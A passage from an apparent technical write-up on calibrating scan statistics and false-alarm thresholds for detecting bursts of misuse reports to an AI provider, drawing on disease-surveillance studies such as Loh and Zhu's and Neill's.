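| None | 3 | 73% | 91% | 6% | 9% |
| 20% | 1 | 39% | 4% | 37% | 4% |
| 20% | 2 | 77% | 52% | 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 3 | 94% | 87% | 25% | 9% |

The combined scan's rate stayed at or below 10% in every row. Pinto explains that it exceeded 5% on overdispersed data because the alarm thresholds came from simulated Poisson data. Her space-time version had similar rates, between 3% and 11%.

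In the table, the zero-inflated scan did worse than the plain Poisson scan when counts were overdispersed but had no excess zeros. A small example suggests why. Suppose the five cells with μ = 4 and p = 0.1 hold 14, 14, 0, 0 and 0 reports, a pattern that batches could easily produce. The total is 28 again, so the Poisson score is still 2.4. The zero-inflated scan treats all three zeros as structural, estimates that the rate has risen 3.5-fold, and gives a score of 14.6. A provider with batched reports should not use the zero-inflated score unless it has merged the batches first or uses a combined model.

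The wrong correction also makes the scan miss more clusters. With 20% structural zeros and a φ of 2, the combined scan detected 37% of clusters where the rate was 50% higher, 90% where it had doubled and 99% where it had tripled. The scan corrected only for overdispersion detected 49% of the doubled clusters, although its false-alarm rate was similar.

The Poisson scan detected every doubling of the rate, but it also reported a cluster in 77% of the data sets that had none. It also located clusters poorly. When the rate had tripled, on average only 27% of the municipalities it flagged belonged to the true cluster, compared with 95% for the combined scan. For a misuse team, an alarm that flags mostly the wrong categories could waste nearly as much time as a false alarm.

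### What the correction costs

A corrected scan needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. With 200 windows, the required score is about 6.06, so a φ of 4 raises the required Poisson score to 24.2. In the fraud window, 64 reports in a day used to be enough. Now it takes 92, or 130% more than expected. (For the batch example, the exact threshold is 94, because the normal approximation slightly understates the upper tail.)

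A steady 60% rise adds 6.08/φ to the score each day, so the delay is roughly proportional to φ:

| φ | Reports needed in one day, if 40 are expected | Rise above expected | Days for a steady 60% rise to reach a score of 6.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 88% | 2 |
| 4 | 92 | 130% | 4 |
| 9 | 123 | 208% | 9 |

These figures are for a burst with exactly 64 reports every day. Real counts would vary around 64 with a standard deviation of 16 when φ is 4, so only about one day in twenty would reach 92. The threshold also depends on φ, which has to be estimated. If the estimate from 100 quiet days is 4, the true value could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.4, which puts the one-day threshold between 85 and 102 reports.

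Detection takes even longer if the scan tests every window length from one to seven days. The required score is then about 7.9, so a φ of 4 delays the alarm until the sixth day.

Counting incidents instead of reports removes much of the added delay in detection. The same 60% rise, from 20 incidents a day to 32, reaches the original threshold on the second day instead of the fourth. With all seven window lengths, the alarm comes on the third day instead of the sixth.

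This advantage holds whenever batch sizes vary. When the number of incidents rises by some percentage and their sizes stay the same, merging reports divides the Poisson score by the average batch size, E[K]. Correcting the raw reports divides it by E[K²]/E[K], which is at least as large because E[K²] is never less than the square of E[K], and the two divisors are equal only if every incident produces the same number of reports. For bursts in which existing incidents grow larger, the corrected report count is the better choice.

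The uncorrected scan raised alarms on about nine in ten ordinary days, so it would be misleading to compare its one-day detection time with the corrected scan's four days.

### Cells that rise and fall together

All three scores have trouble with swings that many cells share, the problem Loh and Zhu studied. The negative binomial and zero-inflated models let each cell vary, but they assume the cells vary independently, in which case high and low cells partly cancel out within a window.

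If the cells in the example stream share a 20% swing, a provider that fits a negative binomial model to single cells would correctly find α = 0.04 and φ = 1.16 for them. The model then gives the fraud window the same φ, but the true value is 2.6. A z of 3.48 is therefore only 2.3 standard deviations, which a window exceeds on 1% of ordinary days instead of 0.025%. With 200 windows, an average of two would pass the threshold each day, though they would cluster on days when the whole stream is up. For a window covering the whole stream, φ is 9, and a false alarm would occur about one day in ten. Batches that scatter over several languages cause the same error.

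A quasi-Poisson scan can avoid part of this by measuring φ separately for each window size. Dividing the fraud window's score by its φ of 2.6 gives 2.3, with a realistic one-window p-value of about 0.015. But this correction is too severe for the day in question. The other 40 cells held 160 reports, exactly as expected, so there was probably no large shared swing. Taking those cells into account would reduce the uncertainty about the shared factor from 20% to about 7% and the fraud window's φ from 2.6 to about 1.2, giving a score of about 5. None of the three expectation-based scores uses counts from outside the window, so each is the same whether the rest of the stream is quiet or up by 20%.

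*Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration*, which looks for repeated or missing stretches of DNA, does use an outside comparison. It uses a control sample to rescale positions so that the test sample should be spread evenly if nothing is unusual. It then finds the moving window with the most points and calculates how large that maximum should be by chance, allowing for overlap between windows. A provider could try something similar for misuse reports, with harmless complaints as the control. Any swing that affected both streams equally would cancel out. But the method still assumes Poisson events, so batches of misuse reports would continue to cause false alarms.

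## Correcting the reference distribution when cells move together

A provider can also keep the score and change the distribution it is compared with. The usual Monte Carlo test uses artificial days made of independent Poisson counts. If these days contained the same shared swings as real quiet days, their highest scores would be as high too, and the p-value would be right even though the score assumes independence. The artificial days can come from a fitted model or directly from past data.

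### Loh and Zhu's procedure

Loh and Zhu use a model. They add one term to the usual Poisson regression:

log(rate in place i) = log(expected count) + Z_i.

Z_i is a random effect, drawn afresh for each artificial data set. It is positive in places that happen to be busy and negative in places that happen to be quiet. The Z values are normal with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between two places falls with the distance between them, at a speed set by a range parameter. Once the model has drawn the rates, the counts are independent Poisson counts. The procedure has five steps:

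1. Run the ordinary scan and set aside the places and periods with apparent clusters.
2. Fit the model to the remaining data.
3. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model and record the largest score in each.
4. Compare the scores of the real data with this reference distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the clusters found in step 4 are similar to those left out in step 2.

Loh and Zhu suggest a lenient significance level of 0.1 for step 1 and assume that real clusters are rare. They have no proof that the procedure arrives at the right parameters.

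Step 1 sets aside everything the ordinary scan flags. In a stream like the example with a φ of 4, where that scan raises an alarm on nine ordinary days in ten, this would leave little data, all of it unusually calm. In both of their applications, Loh and Zhu instead fitted the model to an earlier period that they treated as normal. A provider could do the same, or use a corrected score in step 1.

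### Brain cancer in New Mexico and chickenpox in France

The first application covers 1,175 cases of brain cancer in New Mexico's 32 counties from 1973 to 1991. Without adjustment for age, sex or race, the ordinary scan found a cluster of seven counties with a p-value of 0.009. Loh and Zhu fitted their model to the years up to 1982 and estimated σ at 0.18, so county rates typically differed from expectation by about 18%. They then simulated 999 data sets from this model, which gave a p-value of 0.25 for 1983 to 1991. An earlier analysis that adjusted for age, sex and race had given 0.07, so the random effect probably partly reflects differences between the counties' populations.

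The second application uses chickenpox reports from 22 French regions, covering 117 four-week periods from 1997 to 2005. The ordinary scan found a cluster significant at the 0.05 level in 109 of the 117 periods. After Loh and Zhu fitted the model to data from 1996, only 2 periods had a cluster significant at that level, and 6 had one significant at the 0.1 level.

This correction looks too strong. Even with no outbreaks, a well-calibrated test would find about 6 periods significant at 0.05 and 12 at 0.1. The evidence is clearer in a later step, where Loh and Zhu converted the p-values to normal scores. Correct p-values would give a standard deviation of 1, but the bulk of these had a standard deviation of 0.55, so the p-values were bunched around the middle. The estimate of σ was 1.05, so rates nearly three times as high as expected, or a third as high, were common. Some of that variation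 is probably seasonal change and lasting differences between regions, which belong in the expected count. A provider should therefore fit the random effect to forecast errors rather than raw counts.

Loh and Zhu then corrected for testing many periods by using the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported clusters that are false. The estimated rates for the three most significant periods were 12%, 17% and 26%, all above the 10% limit, so no cluster remained significant.

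When Loh and Zhu applied the procedure to artificial New Mexico data without clusters, the error went the other way. The share of small p-values fell substantially but stayed above the nominal level. When they used the true parameters instead of estimates, the share came very close to that level. They attribute the remaining excess to the range parameter, which is hard to estimate from 32 counties. Adding 32 locations and multiplying the disease rate by five reduced the uncertainty in that parameter by 40%.

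### What replaces distance between cells

Harm categories and languages have no locations on a map, but a provider can use hundreds of days of data to measure how cells move together. For each cell and day, it can calculate a relative forecast error, count/expected − 1. It can then multiply the errors of two cells and average the products over many days. Poisson noise is independent between cells, so it averages out and leaves the covariance of their rates. For two cells that share a 20% swing, the average product is 0.2², or 0.04.

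Correlations estimated from single pairs of cells are too noisy to be useful. If the expected count in each cell is 4 reports, a shared 20% swing produces a correlation of only 0.14, and with 100 days of data the standard error is about 0.1. An analyst could dismiss each of the 1,225 pairwise correlations as noise, although together they raise φ for the whole stream to 9.

The solution is to pool pairs by what they have in common. In the example, 225 pairs share a harm category, 100 share a language and 900 share neither. Suppose the average product is 0.07 for pairs that share a category, 0.05 for pairs that share a language and 0.04 for the rest. The 0.04 must come from an effect shared by every cell on the same day. Subtracting it from the other two averages leaves a variance of 0.03 for category effects and 0.01 for language effects.

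These three numbers determine φ for any window. In the fraud window, the day effect and the category effect apply to all ten cells, while the ten language effects mostly cancel out. The relative variance of the window's rate is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01/10 = 0.071, so φ is 1 + 40 × 0.071 = 3.8. The same calculation gives 1.3 for a single cell and 10.4 for the whole stream.

Two other shared effects are worth including, one for the source of the reports and one for the prompts. One police unit or classifier may supply reports to many cells, and counts in all of them will rise when the unit changes its habits or the classifier's settings change. Cells may also share a family of prompts that users copy from each other. Including this effect makes the usual amount of copying part of the reference distribution, so only unusually fast spread raises an alarm. That is the right standard, provided the quiet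 period contains no large campaign that would inflate the estimate of usual copying.

Even on a map, distance may be the wrong measure. Loh and Zhu note that good transport can closely link distant regions, but they used physical distance because they had no clear alternative. Ahmed, Cucala and Genin (2019), in *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic*, replace distance with a table of weights that describes which places influence each other. They try several tables and keep the one that maximises Moran's I, an index of how similar linked places are. In simulations on the 94 French *départements*, they linked places that share a border when generating the data, but let the method choose only among nearest-neighbour tables. Using the wrong table raised false positives slightly, but much less than ignoring the correlation did.

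Ahmed and colleagues then filter the correlation out of the data and scan what is left. For median incomes in 953 districts of Paris, this reduced the number of significant clusters from five to two. The filter is designed for continuous data, so it would not suit cells with four reports a day, but a provider could still use the selection step. The provider could draw up tables based on shared accounts, shared reporters or similar prompts, and keep the one that best matches how forecast errors move together on quiet days.

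### Simulating days with shared effects

To create an artificial day, the provider draws one day factor, five category factors and ten language factors, and multiplies each cell's expected count by the three that apply to it. It then draws a Poisson number of incidents for each cell and gives each incident a batch size drawn at random from past incidents. Loh and Zhu's model has no batches, so a provider that counts raw reports has to add the batch sizes itself. If the scan tests windows of several days, the factors should persist from one day to the next as they do in the real data.

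In the simplest case, all cells share a 20% swing and there are no batches. With 200 windows, a rough calculation puts the simulated 5% alarm threshold for the fraud window at about 76 reports. The threshold is 64 under the Poisson test, and 81 if the score is divided by the window's φ of 2.6 and the p-value is then multiplied by 200. The simulated threshold is lower than 81 because all windows rise on the same days, so the false alarms fall on fewer days, which multiplying by 200 ignores.

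Keeping the raw score, however, makes the scan less sensitive to narrow bursts, because the swings of the broad windows raise the threshold. A count of 76 in the fraud window gives a score of 12.8, which then becomes the threshold for every window. If the scan also tests single cells, which vary little more than a Poisson model predicts, a cell with 4 expected reports will need 18 to raise an alarm. If its score were divided by its own φ of 1.16, it would need only 14.

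It is better to combine the two corrections by dividing each window's score by the φ for its size, and doing so on the real day and the artificial days alike. (Dividing only the real day's score would correct for the same variance twice, because these artificial days already contain it.)

### Resampling whole weeks

A provider that doesn't trust any statistical model can build artificial histories from real ones. It cuts a quiet period into weeks and draws weeks at random, keeping each week's counts for all 50 cells together, along with their expected counts. Because the resampling never separates the cells from each other, it preserves shared swings, batches, and links between cells that nobody has thought of. Starting every week on the same weekday preserves the weekly pattern.

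Drawing single days instead would destroy the correlation between days. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, tested the effect on 1,000 artificial series of 120 observations, in which neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.5 and nothing changed. A test at the 5% level that shuffled single observations falsely detected a change in 48.8% of the series. Shuffling blocks of 5 observations reduced this to 10.4%, blocks of 10 to 7.3% and blocks of 20 to 4.5%. But the share of real changes detected also fell, from 70% with blocks of 5 to 22% with blocks of 20, which leave only six blocks to shuffle. *DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in how variables depend on each other, found a similar pattern, with false-alarm rates of 24.5% for single observations and between 3.5% and 5% for blocks.

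Song's test compares the early part of a series with the late part, so it is sensitive to correlation over long periods. For a scan whose longest window is seven days, the correlation has to be right only within seven days. Week-long blocks preserve that correlation except in windows that cross the join between two blocks. With a φ of 4 for single days and a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, φ for a full week is 9.7. A join after the third day lowers it to 7.9. Four-week blocks would make joins rarer, but a year contains only 13 such blocks.

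Resampling does not create new information. If a window lies within one block, its score on the artificial day is its score on some past day, and drawing 9,999 weeks from a year of data just repeats the same 52 weeks. The method is useful mainly when the provider wants to refit the baseline to each artificial history, so that the reference distribution includes forecast errors. A daily alarm can use the same data in an easier way.

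### Ranking today among past days

The provider runs the scan on every day of the quiet period, forecasting each day from earlier data only, and records the largest score. Today's p-value is then

p = (1 + number of past days with a score at least as high as today's) / (1 + number of past days).

This is the Monte Carlo formula with real days in place of artificial ones. In machine learning, it is called conformal anomaly detection. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee of valid p-values comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. Even a plain Poisson score therefore gives valid p-values, although a better score will find more bursts.

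The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if today is quiet, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the past scores. Trends break this condition, and so do weekday differences that the forecast doesn't account for.

With 365 past days, the p-value can't fall below 1/366, or 0.0027. Thresholds for rare alarms are also imprecise. For one false alarm a month, the provider would use roughly the twelfth-highest past score, and the true daily false alarm rate would be 3.3%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. For one a year, it would use the highest score. That gives the right rate on average, but the true rate has a one in twenty chance of being three or more a year. These figures assume independent days, and runs of busy days make the thresholds even less precise.

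Undetected bursts in the quiet period raise p-values. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers among the reference scores make the test conservative. If ten of the 365 days contained large bursts, a slightly smaller burst today would have a p-value of at least 11/366, or about 0.03, even if it scored higher than all the other days.

### Extending the tail

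To get smaller p-values, the provider can fit a curve to the past maxima and extrapolate. A common choice for maxima is the Gumbel distribution, which gives

p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(score − m)/b)),

where b is the standard deviation of the maxima times √6/π, and m is their mean minus 0.577b. If past maxima have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, then b is 3.1 and m is 6.2. A score of 30 has a p-value of about 0.0005, which corresponds to one day in five and a half years.

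Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010) tested this in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, using a map of 245 counties in the north-eastern United States. They simulated 100 million data sets without clusters to find the true distribution of the largest score, then fitted curves to the largest scores from sets of only 999 simulations. When the intended false-alarm rate was 0.00001, the Gumbel curve gave an actual rate of 0.000006, which is slightly cautious. Normal, lognormal and gamma curves all gave p-values that were too small.

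The Gumbel curve was less accurate when Abrams and colleagues limited the windows to single counties. The true false-alarm rate was then 0.00002 instead of the intended 0.00001, perhaps because the maximum was taken over 245 windows instead of tens of thousands. A misuse scan with 66 or 200 windows is closer to the single-county case.

More importantly, their data were independent by design. Suppose an incident with 200 reports in one day occurs once every three years. A given year then has a 72% chance of containing none. When one falls in the fraud window on top of the usual 40 reports, the score is 230, and the Gumbel curve above gives a p-value of about 10⁻³¹, even though such incidents happen every three years.

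A generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes only the scores above a high threshold, and its shape parameter ξ controls how quickly the tail fades. For a score that exceeds the threshold by y,

p = (share of past days above the threshold) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ now sets the scale of the tail. Suppose 37 of 365 past days scored above 12, σ is 4 and today's score is 30, so y is 18. If ξ is 0.2, the p-value is 0.004. If ξ is close to 0, it is 0.001, and if ξ is −0.2, it is 0.000001. With 37 scores the standard error of ξ is about 0.16, so a year of data can barely distinguish between these values.

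A negative ξ also gives the distribution an upper limit. At −0.25 the limit in this example is 28, so a score of 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the limit to lie above the observed score. The resulting p-value is usable, but it still depends on a shape that the data barely determine. A provider can reasonably use a fitted tail to decide which of two alarms to investigate first, but it would be unwise to use one to report that an alarm should occur once in a thousand years.

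### Neill's comparison on health data

Neill compared simulated p-values with ranking each day's score among those of past days, using the four Allegheny County data sets and twelve methods. Each method paired one of three scores with one of four ways of setting the expected count. The scores were Kulldorff's, the expectation-based Poisson score and an expectation-based Gaussian score that takes each district's variance from past data.

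He added 12,000 simulated outbreaks to the real counts, 1,000 for each combination of data set and outbreak size. Small outbreaks affected up to 10 postal districts, medium ones 10 to 20, and large ones the whole county. Each lasted a week and grew steadily. A large outbreak added about 10 emergency visits to the normal daily total of 34 on the first day, 20 on the second, and so on. An outbreak counted as detected once its score passed a threshold that would give only one false alarm a month on the original data.

 

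On the original sales data, without added outbreaks, tests using simulated p-values flagged between 11% and 57% of days at the 0.05 level, depending on the method. On emergency visits, the two Poisson scores flagged close to 5% of days, but the Gaussian score flagged between 33% and 47%, probably because a normal distribution poorly describes districts with 0.4 visits a day.

Ranking each day's raw score against those of past days usually detected outbreaks sooner than using simulated p-values did. Fitting a Gumbel curve to the simulated scores removed most of this disadvantage, but the p-values were still far from the actual false alarm rates. Neill had to set the p-value threshold as low as 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for one method to get one false alarm a month.

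The score thresholds also differed widely between data sets. With the Poisson score and a 28-day average as the forecast, limiting false alarms to one a month required a threshold of 6.7 for emergency visits and 68.6 for cough and cold medicine. Adjusting the forecast for season and day of the week lowered the medicine threshold to 26.8, so a provider should improve its forecast before it calibrates thresholds.

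The table compares Kulldorff's score with the expectation-based Poisson score, using forecasts with both adjustments. Neill counted a missed outbreak as taking seven days.

| Daily data | County-wide outbreaks detected, Kulldorff | County-wide outbreaks detected, Poisson | Days to detect small outbreaks, Kulldorff | Days to detect small outbreaks, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 40% | 100% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
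| Thermometers | 12% | 93% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Anti-fever medicine | 24% | 84% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Cough and cold medicine | 61% | 99% | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Kulldorff's score compares an area with the rest of the county. This hides wide outbreaks but also cancels shared swings, which probably explains why the score found small outbreaks sooner in the two data sets with high counts. A provider with thousands of reports a day might want both scores. Neill warns that running two detectors requires a stricter threshold for each. The provider can account for this by recording the smaller of the two p-values each day and ranking today's value among those of past days.

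Neill recommends calibrating scores on at least a full year of past data instead of simulations, so that the calibration covers holidays and seasons. If those data aren't available, he suggests Gumbel p-values with a threshold well below 0.05. His evidence comes from one county and simple artificial outbreaks, with no reporting delays. He also set the thresholds on the same days to which he added the outbreaks, so false alarms could be more frequent on new data.

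### When past days mislead

A year of past scores is a poor guide if the stream has changed. Suppose use of the model doubles and all cells share a 20% swing. For the whole stream, φ rises from 9 to 17. If the stream's raw score used to exceed a threshold on 5% of quiet days, it now exceeds that threshold on about 12%. Dividing each day's score by the φ that applied at the time makes old and new scores comparable. If the extra variance comes only from batches, growth does much less harm, because φ then does not depend on volume.

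The provider can also give recent days more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes weights that shrink by a constant factor with each day of age. With a factor of 0.98, a day loses half its weight in about five weeks, and the weights of all past days add up to at most 49 times the current day's weight. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/50, so the provider cannot set a threshold for alarms rarer than one in 50 days.

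A model release is harder to handle because forecasts are least accurate when users are trying out new ways to misuse the model. Ranking days in a release week among ordinary days would cause false alarms, but ranking them only among days from earlier release weeks leaves little data. Six releases provide 42 days, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/43.

Simulation is more useful here because the provider can change the model's parameters. If daily totals in past release weeks missed the forecast by 40% instead of 20%, the provider can draw the day factor with a standard deviation of 0.4. φ for the whole stream is then 33, and a 60% rise in every cell is only 1.5 standard deviations above expectation. In the first days after a release, the scan can realistically detect only narrow bursts.

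### Which correction to use

The choice depends on how φ changes with the size of the window and on how much comparable past data the provider has.

| Pattern in the quiet period | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| φ near 1 for all windows | Independent reports | Ordinary Poisson simulation |
| φ above 1 and the same for all windows | Batches within one cell and day | Merge reports, or divide the score by φ |
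| φ rises as cells are added, then levels off | Batches scattered over several cells | Merge reports, or divide each score by the φ for its window size |
| φ is higher in busier cells, but cells vary independently | Separate swings in each cell | Negative binomial score |
| φ keeps rising as cells are added | Swings shared by many cells | Divide by φ for each window size, then simulate shared effects or rank among past days |
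| φ rises as days are added | Persistence or delayed copying | Resample whole weeks, or rank among past days using the same window lengths |
| More zeros than the fitted model predicts | Cells that could not record reports | Zero-inflated score, combined with φ if counts are also overdispersed |
| Several patterns, with a year of comparable data | Mixed | Rank among past days |
| Several patterns, with little comparable data | Mixed, or a recent release | Simulate shared effects and batches, with wider swings |

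## Running the scan daily and testing its false-alarm rate

A correct p-value limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single day's scan. A scan that runs every morning with a p-value threshold of 0.05 will raise about 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms in a year without bursts. In a year with the same number of false alarms and three detected bursts, about one alarm in seven is real.

A more practical approach is to decide how many false alarms reviewers can investigate each year, then calculate the threshold from that number. Allowing two a year gives a daily threshold of 2/365, or about 0.0055. With 999 artificial days in the reference distribution, today triggers an alarm only if at most four of them score as high as today or higher. If the provider ranks today among 365 past days instead, at most one can score that high.

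With 200 windows and a φ of 4, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0055 raises the number of reports the fraud window needs in a day only from 92 to about 101.

The false-alarm budget has to cover every scan the provider runs. If five products are scanned separately each day and share a budget of two false alarms a year, each daily scan needs a threshold of 0.0011. That is too low to reach by ranking a day's result against a single year of past days.

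Reviewers stop using a detector that produces more alerts than they can review. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors up to 5 million health data points a day. Fixed thresholds produced tens of thousands of alerts daily, and the reviewers went back to browsing the data by hand. They also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the thresholds were wrong. The group then ranked data points by how far they departed from expectation, and let reviewers stop when the list became uninteresting. Reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently, although the comparison was largely with manual browsing. A misuse team could likewise review the highest-scoring window every day and call it an alarm only if its score passes the threshold.

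### Recurrence intervals and runs of false alarms

Health departments often state the threshold as a recurrence interval, which is the time between scans divided by the p-value. For a daily scan, a p-value of 0.0055 gives 182 days. In a quiet stream, a score at least that high should occur on average once every 182 days.

Recurrence-interval thresholds vary in practice. *Biochemical Phenotypes to Discriminate Microbial Subpopulations and Improve Outbreak Detection* used 365 days for bacterial samples, which allows one expected false signal a year. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* cites a surveillance system that used 100 days for legionellosis, a lung infection. It also cites outbreaks of legionellosis and salmonellosis whose first signals had recurrence intervals of 1.4 and 2.3 years. A threshold that allows one expected false alarm in three years would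 have missed both signals.

The recurrence interval gives the average number of alarm days but not how they are spread over time. Suppose the scan tests windows of one to seven days, φ is 4 and an alarm requires a score of 7.9. Because of batching, one day brings 140 fraud reports instead of 40, and every later day brings exactly 40. The highest corrected score is 18.8 on the first day, 11.5 on the second and 8.3 on the third, so the scan raises three alarms because the busy day is still inside the longer windows.

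Correa's doctoral thesis, *Sistemas Prospectivos para Vigilância Espaço-tempo* (2011), gives an extreme example. She simulated 1,000 series of independent Poisson counts and scanned each one 301 times at the 0.05 level as it grew from 100 to 400 observations. At least one false alarm occurred in 90% of the series when every window had to end at the latest observation, but in only 18% when the scan could also return old clusters. Both scans had a false-alarm rate of about 5% per analysis and therefore the same recurrence interval, but the second kept returning the same past cluster, so its alarms came in much longer runs.

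Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008), in *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health-related surveillance*, showed that the recurrence interval misses important aspects of a detector's performance. In practice, a provider can limit the number of false-alarm runs, since reviewers investigate each run only once. If runs last three days on average, allowing two a year means six false-alarm days, which gives a daily threshold of 6/365, or about 0.016.

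Health systems already merge alarms in this way. *Automated Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Hospitals* combined all alerts from one cluster into a single report, with observed and expected cases for the cluster's whole duration. Window length affects how long a run lasts. In *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey*, weekly scans with windows of up to 30 days found clusters earlier, while windows of up to 90 days kept prolonged clusters significant in later scans.

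A long run can hide a second burst if the scan reports only its top window. The provider can avoid this by scanning the remaining cells separately until the run ends.

### The dispute over repeated scans

When Kulldorff proposed the daily scan in 2001, he corrected for repeated testing by comparing each day's score with the largest score that each artificial history had reached in any analysis up to that day. This correction becomes very strict after a few years, so he also allowed a version that covers only a fixed number of recent analyses.

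In *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014) rejected both versions. They argued that the nominal significance level is unrelated to the recurrence interval or to the average run length, which is the average wait for the first false alarm. In some cases the average run length could be infinite. They strongly opposed using the scan for ongoing surveillance with the usual alarm rules.

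Correa's thesis contains simulations from an earlier draft of that paper. Adjusting for all previous analyses reduced the share of series with a false alarm from 90% to 7%, and adjusting for only the last 100 reduced it to 13%. In 266 much longer series of 20,000 observations each, adjusting for all previous analyses produced an alarm in 38% of the series by the end, while adjusting for the last 100 produced one in every series.

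These figures follow from a short calculation. Under the full adjustment, analysis n raises an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold that the largest of n scores has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the scores are independent, a single score exceeds it with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/n), or about 0.05/n. Combining these probabilities over analyses 100 to 400 gives a 7% chance of at least one alarm, and 20,000 analyses give 42%. With the adjustment fixed at 100 analyses, each analysis has a 0.0005 chance of an alarm, which gives a 14% chance of at least one over 301 analyses.

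The full adjustment makes the detector less sensitive every day it runs. An alarm would eventually come, but half of all such detectors would still have raised none after 1,100 years of daily scans, and the average wait is infinite. The fixed adjustment keeps the false-alarm rate stable, but a user who sets the level at 0.05 gets one false alarm in about 1,950 days instead of one in 20.

Kulldorff and Kleinman replied in 2015 that one of the three daily procedures had behaved exactly as expected in the critics' simulations, and that the objections to the other two rested on misunderstandings. The critics answered that the scan still did not account for future analyses.

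Tango joined the dispute in 2016. According to Allévius and Höhle, he agreed with the critics' conclusion but not their reasons. He thought it unrealistic to consider an indefinite number of future scans, and objected that the average run length ignores where an outbreak is. He saw the real fault as Kulldorff's scan being conditional on the current total instead of relying only on earlier data.

Tango's objection to conditional scans is sound for daily use, for the reasons given in the discussion of baselines. But an expectation-based scan run every day at a threshold of 0.05 would still raise about 18 false alarms a year, even with perfect p-values.

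The critics' warning about nominal levels survives, though "no relationship" goes too far. For the fixed adjustment, the thesis itself converts a p-value into a recurrence interval:

recurrence interval = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(1/A)),

where A is the number of analyses covered. Correa compared this interval, calculated at each series' first alarm, with the time that alarm had taken to arrive, and found no relationship. That is a weak objection. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the strength of the first one says nothing about how long it took, so even a perfect recurrence interval would fail this comparison.

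For a misuse detector, the simplest approach is to leave out the adjustment for earlier scans, set the daily threshold from the number of false alarms allowed per year, and measure the resulting false-alarm rate. All the simulations in the thesis used independent counts, so they cannot show what rate to expect from correlated reports.

### Other ways to control repeated tests

A provider can set the average run length directly. It builds many artificial histories from whole weeks of quiet data, runs the detector on each until the first alarm, and adjusts the threshold until the average wait is long enough. Individual waits vary widely. If the average is 182 days and alarms arrive at random, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm within 19 days and a 14% chance of none in the first year.

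When a provider runs many scans a day, it may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported bursts that are false. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of, say, 20 products and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k/20. It then reports bursts for the products with the k smallest p-values, which keeps the rate at or below 10%. On a day without bursts, every report is false, so a 10% rate means a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, or as many as 36 days with false alarms a year. The procedure is better suited to deciding how many products to investigate once a day is known to be unusual.

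Its guarantee holds when the products are independent and under some forms of positive correlation. To cover every form of correlation among 20 products, the provider must divide the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, which is about 3.6.

More recent sequential methods use e-values. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no burst, so a large value is evidence of a burst. The likelihood ratio for a Poisson window, e^((1 − q)B) × q^C, is an e-value if the provider fixes q in advance instead of choosing the best q after seeing the count. A detector can accumulate these values in a running total R, starting from 0:

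R today = (R yesterday + 1) × today's e-value.

Without a burst, the running total R grows by at most 1 a day on average, so it takes at least A days on average to reach a threshold of A. A provider that wants an average of at least 182 days between false alarms sets A to 182. With 200 windows, it can average their running totals, and the guarantee holds however strongly the windows overlap.

When the e-values are likelihood ratios, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Correa adapts in her thesis as an alternative to the scan. She applied it to 636 cases of meningococcal disease in German states from 2002 to 2008. With thresholds meant to give a false alarm every 4, 8 or 12 quarters, the first alarms came after 5 to 6, 11 to 12 and 17 quarters, respectively, so they could all have been false. With thresholds meant to give one every 24 quarters, only one of three settings raised an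 alarm, in Bavaria.

In the fraud example, a steady 60% rise with independent reports would trigger both the e-value detector and a scan with the same budget on the second day. Batches are a serious problem for the e-value detector, because with the earlier mix of single reports and batches of six, the Poisson likelihood ratio at q = 1.6 averages about 10²¹ on a quiet day instead of 1. Dividing the ratio's logarithm by the φ of 4 lowers the average to 1.09, and dividing the adjusted ratio by 1.09 makes it a valid e-value. The corrected detector raises its alarm on the eighth day, one day later than the scan.

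The guarantee holds even when days are correlated, as long as each day's e-value averages at most 1 given everything that happened before. To meet this strict condition, the forecast must rise after a busy day if busy days tend to follow one another. But a forecast that rises after every busy day will also rise during a real burst and hide part of it.

| Method | What it controls | Does it hold when days are correlated? |
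|---|---|---|
| Recurrence interval | Average number of alarm days | Yes, if the p-values are right on average, but alarms come in runs |
| Adjustment for the last A scans | Chance of a false alarm within A scans | Only if the artificial histories contain the correlation |
| Average run length | Average wait for the first false alarm | Only if the artificial histories contain the correlation |
| False discovery rate across products | Expected share of each day's reports that are false | Yes for each day, if the p-values are right given earlier days |
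| E-value detector | Minimum average wait for a false alarm | Yes, if each day's forecast and variance allow for earlier days |

For most providers, a daily threshold with merged runs seems easiest to explain and check. The e-value detector is attractive for slow campaigns because it has no maximum window length. But with q fixed at 1.6, it will usually miss a rise of less than about 28%, so the provider should average over several values of q.

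### A test on a quiet period

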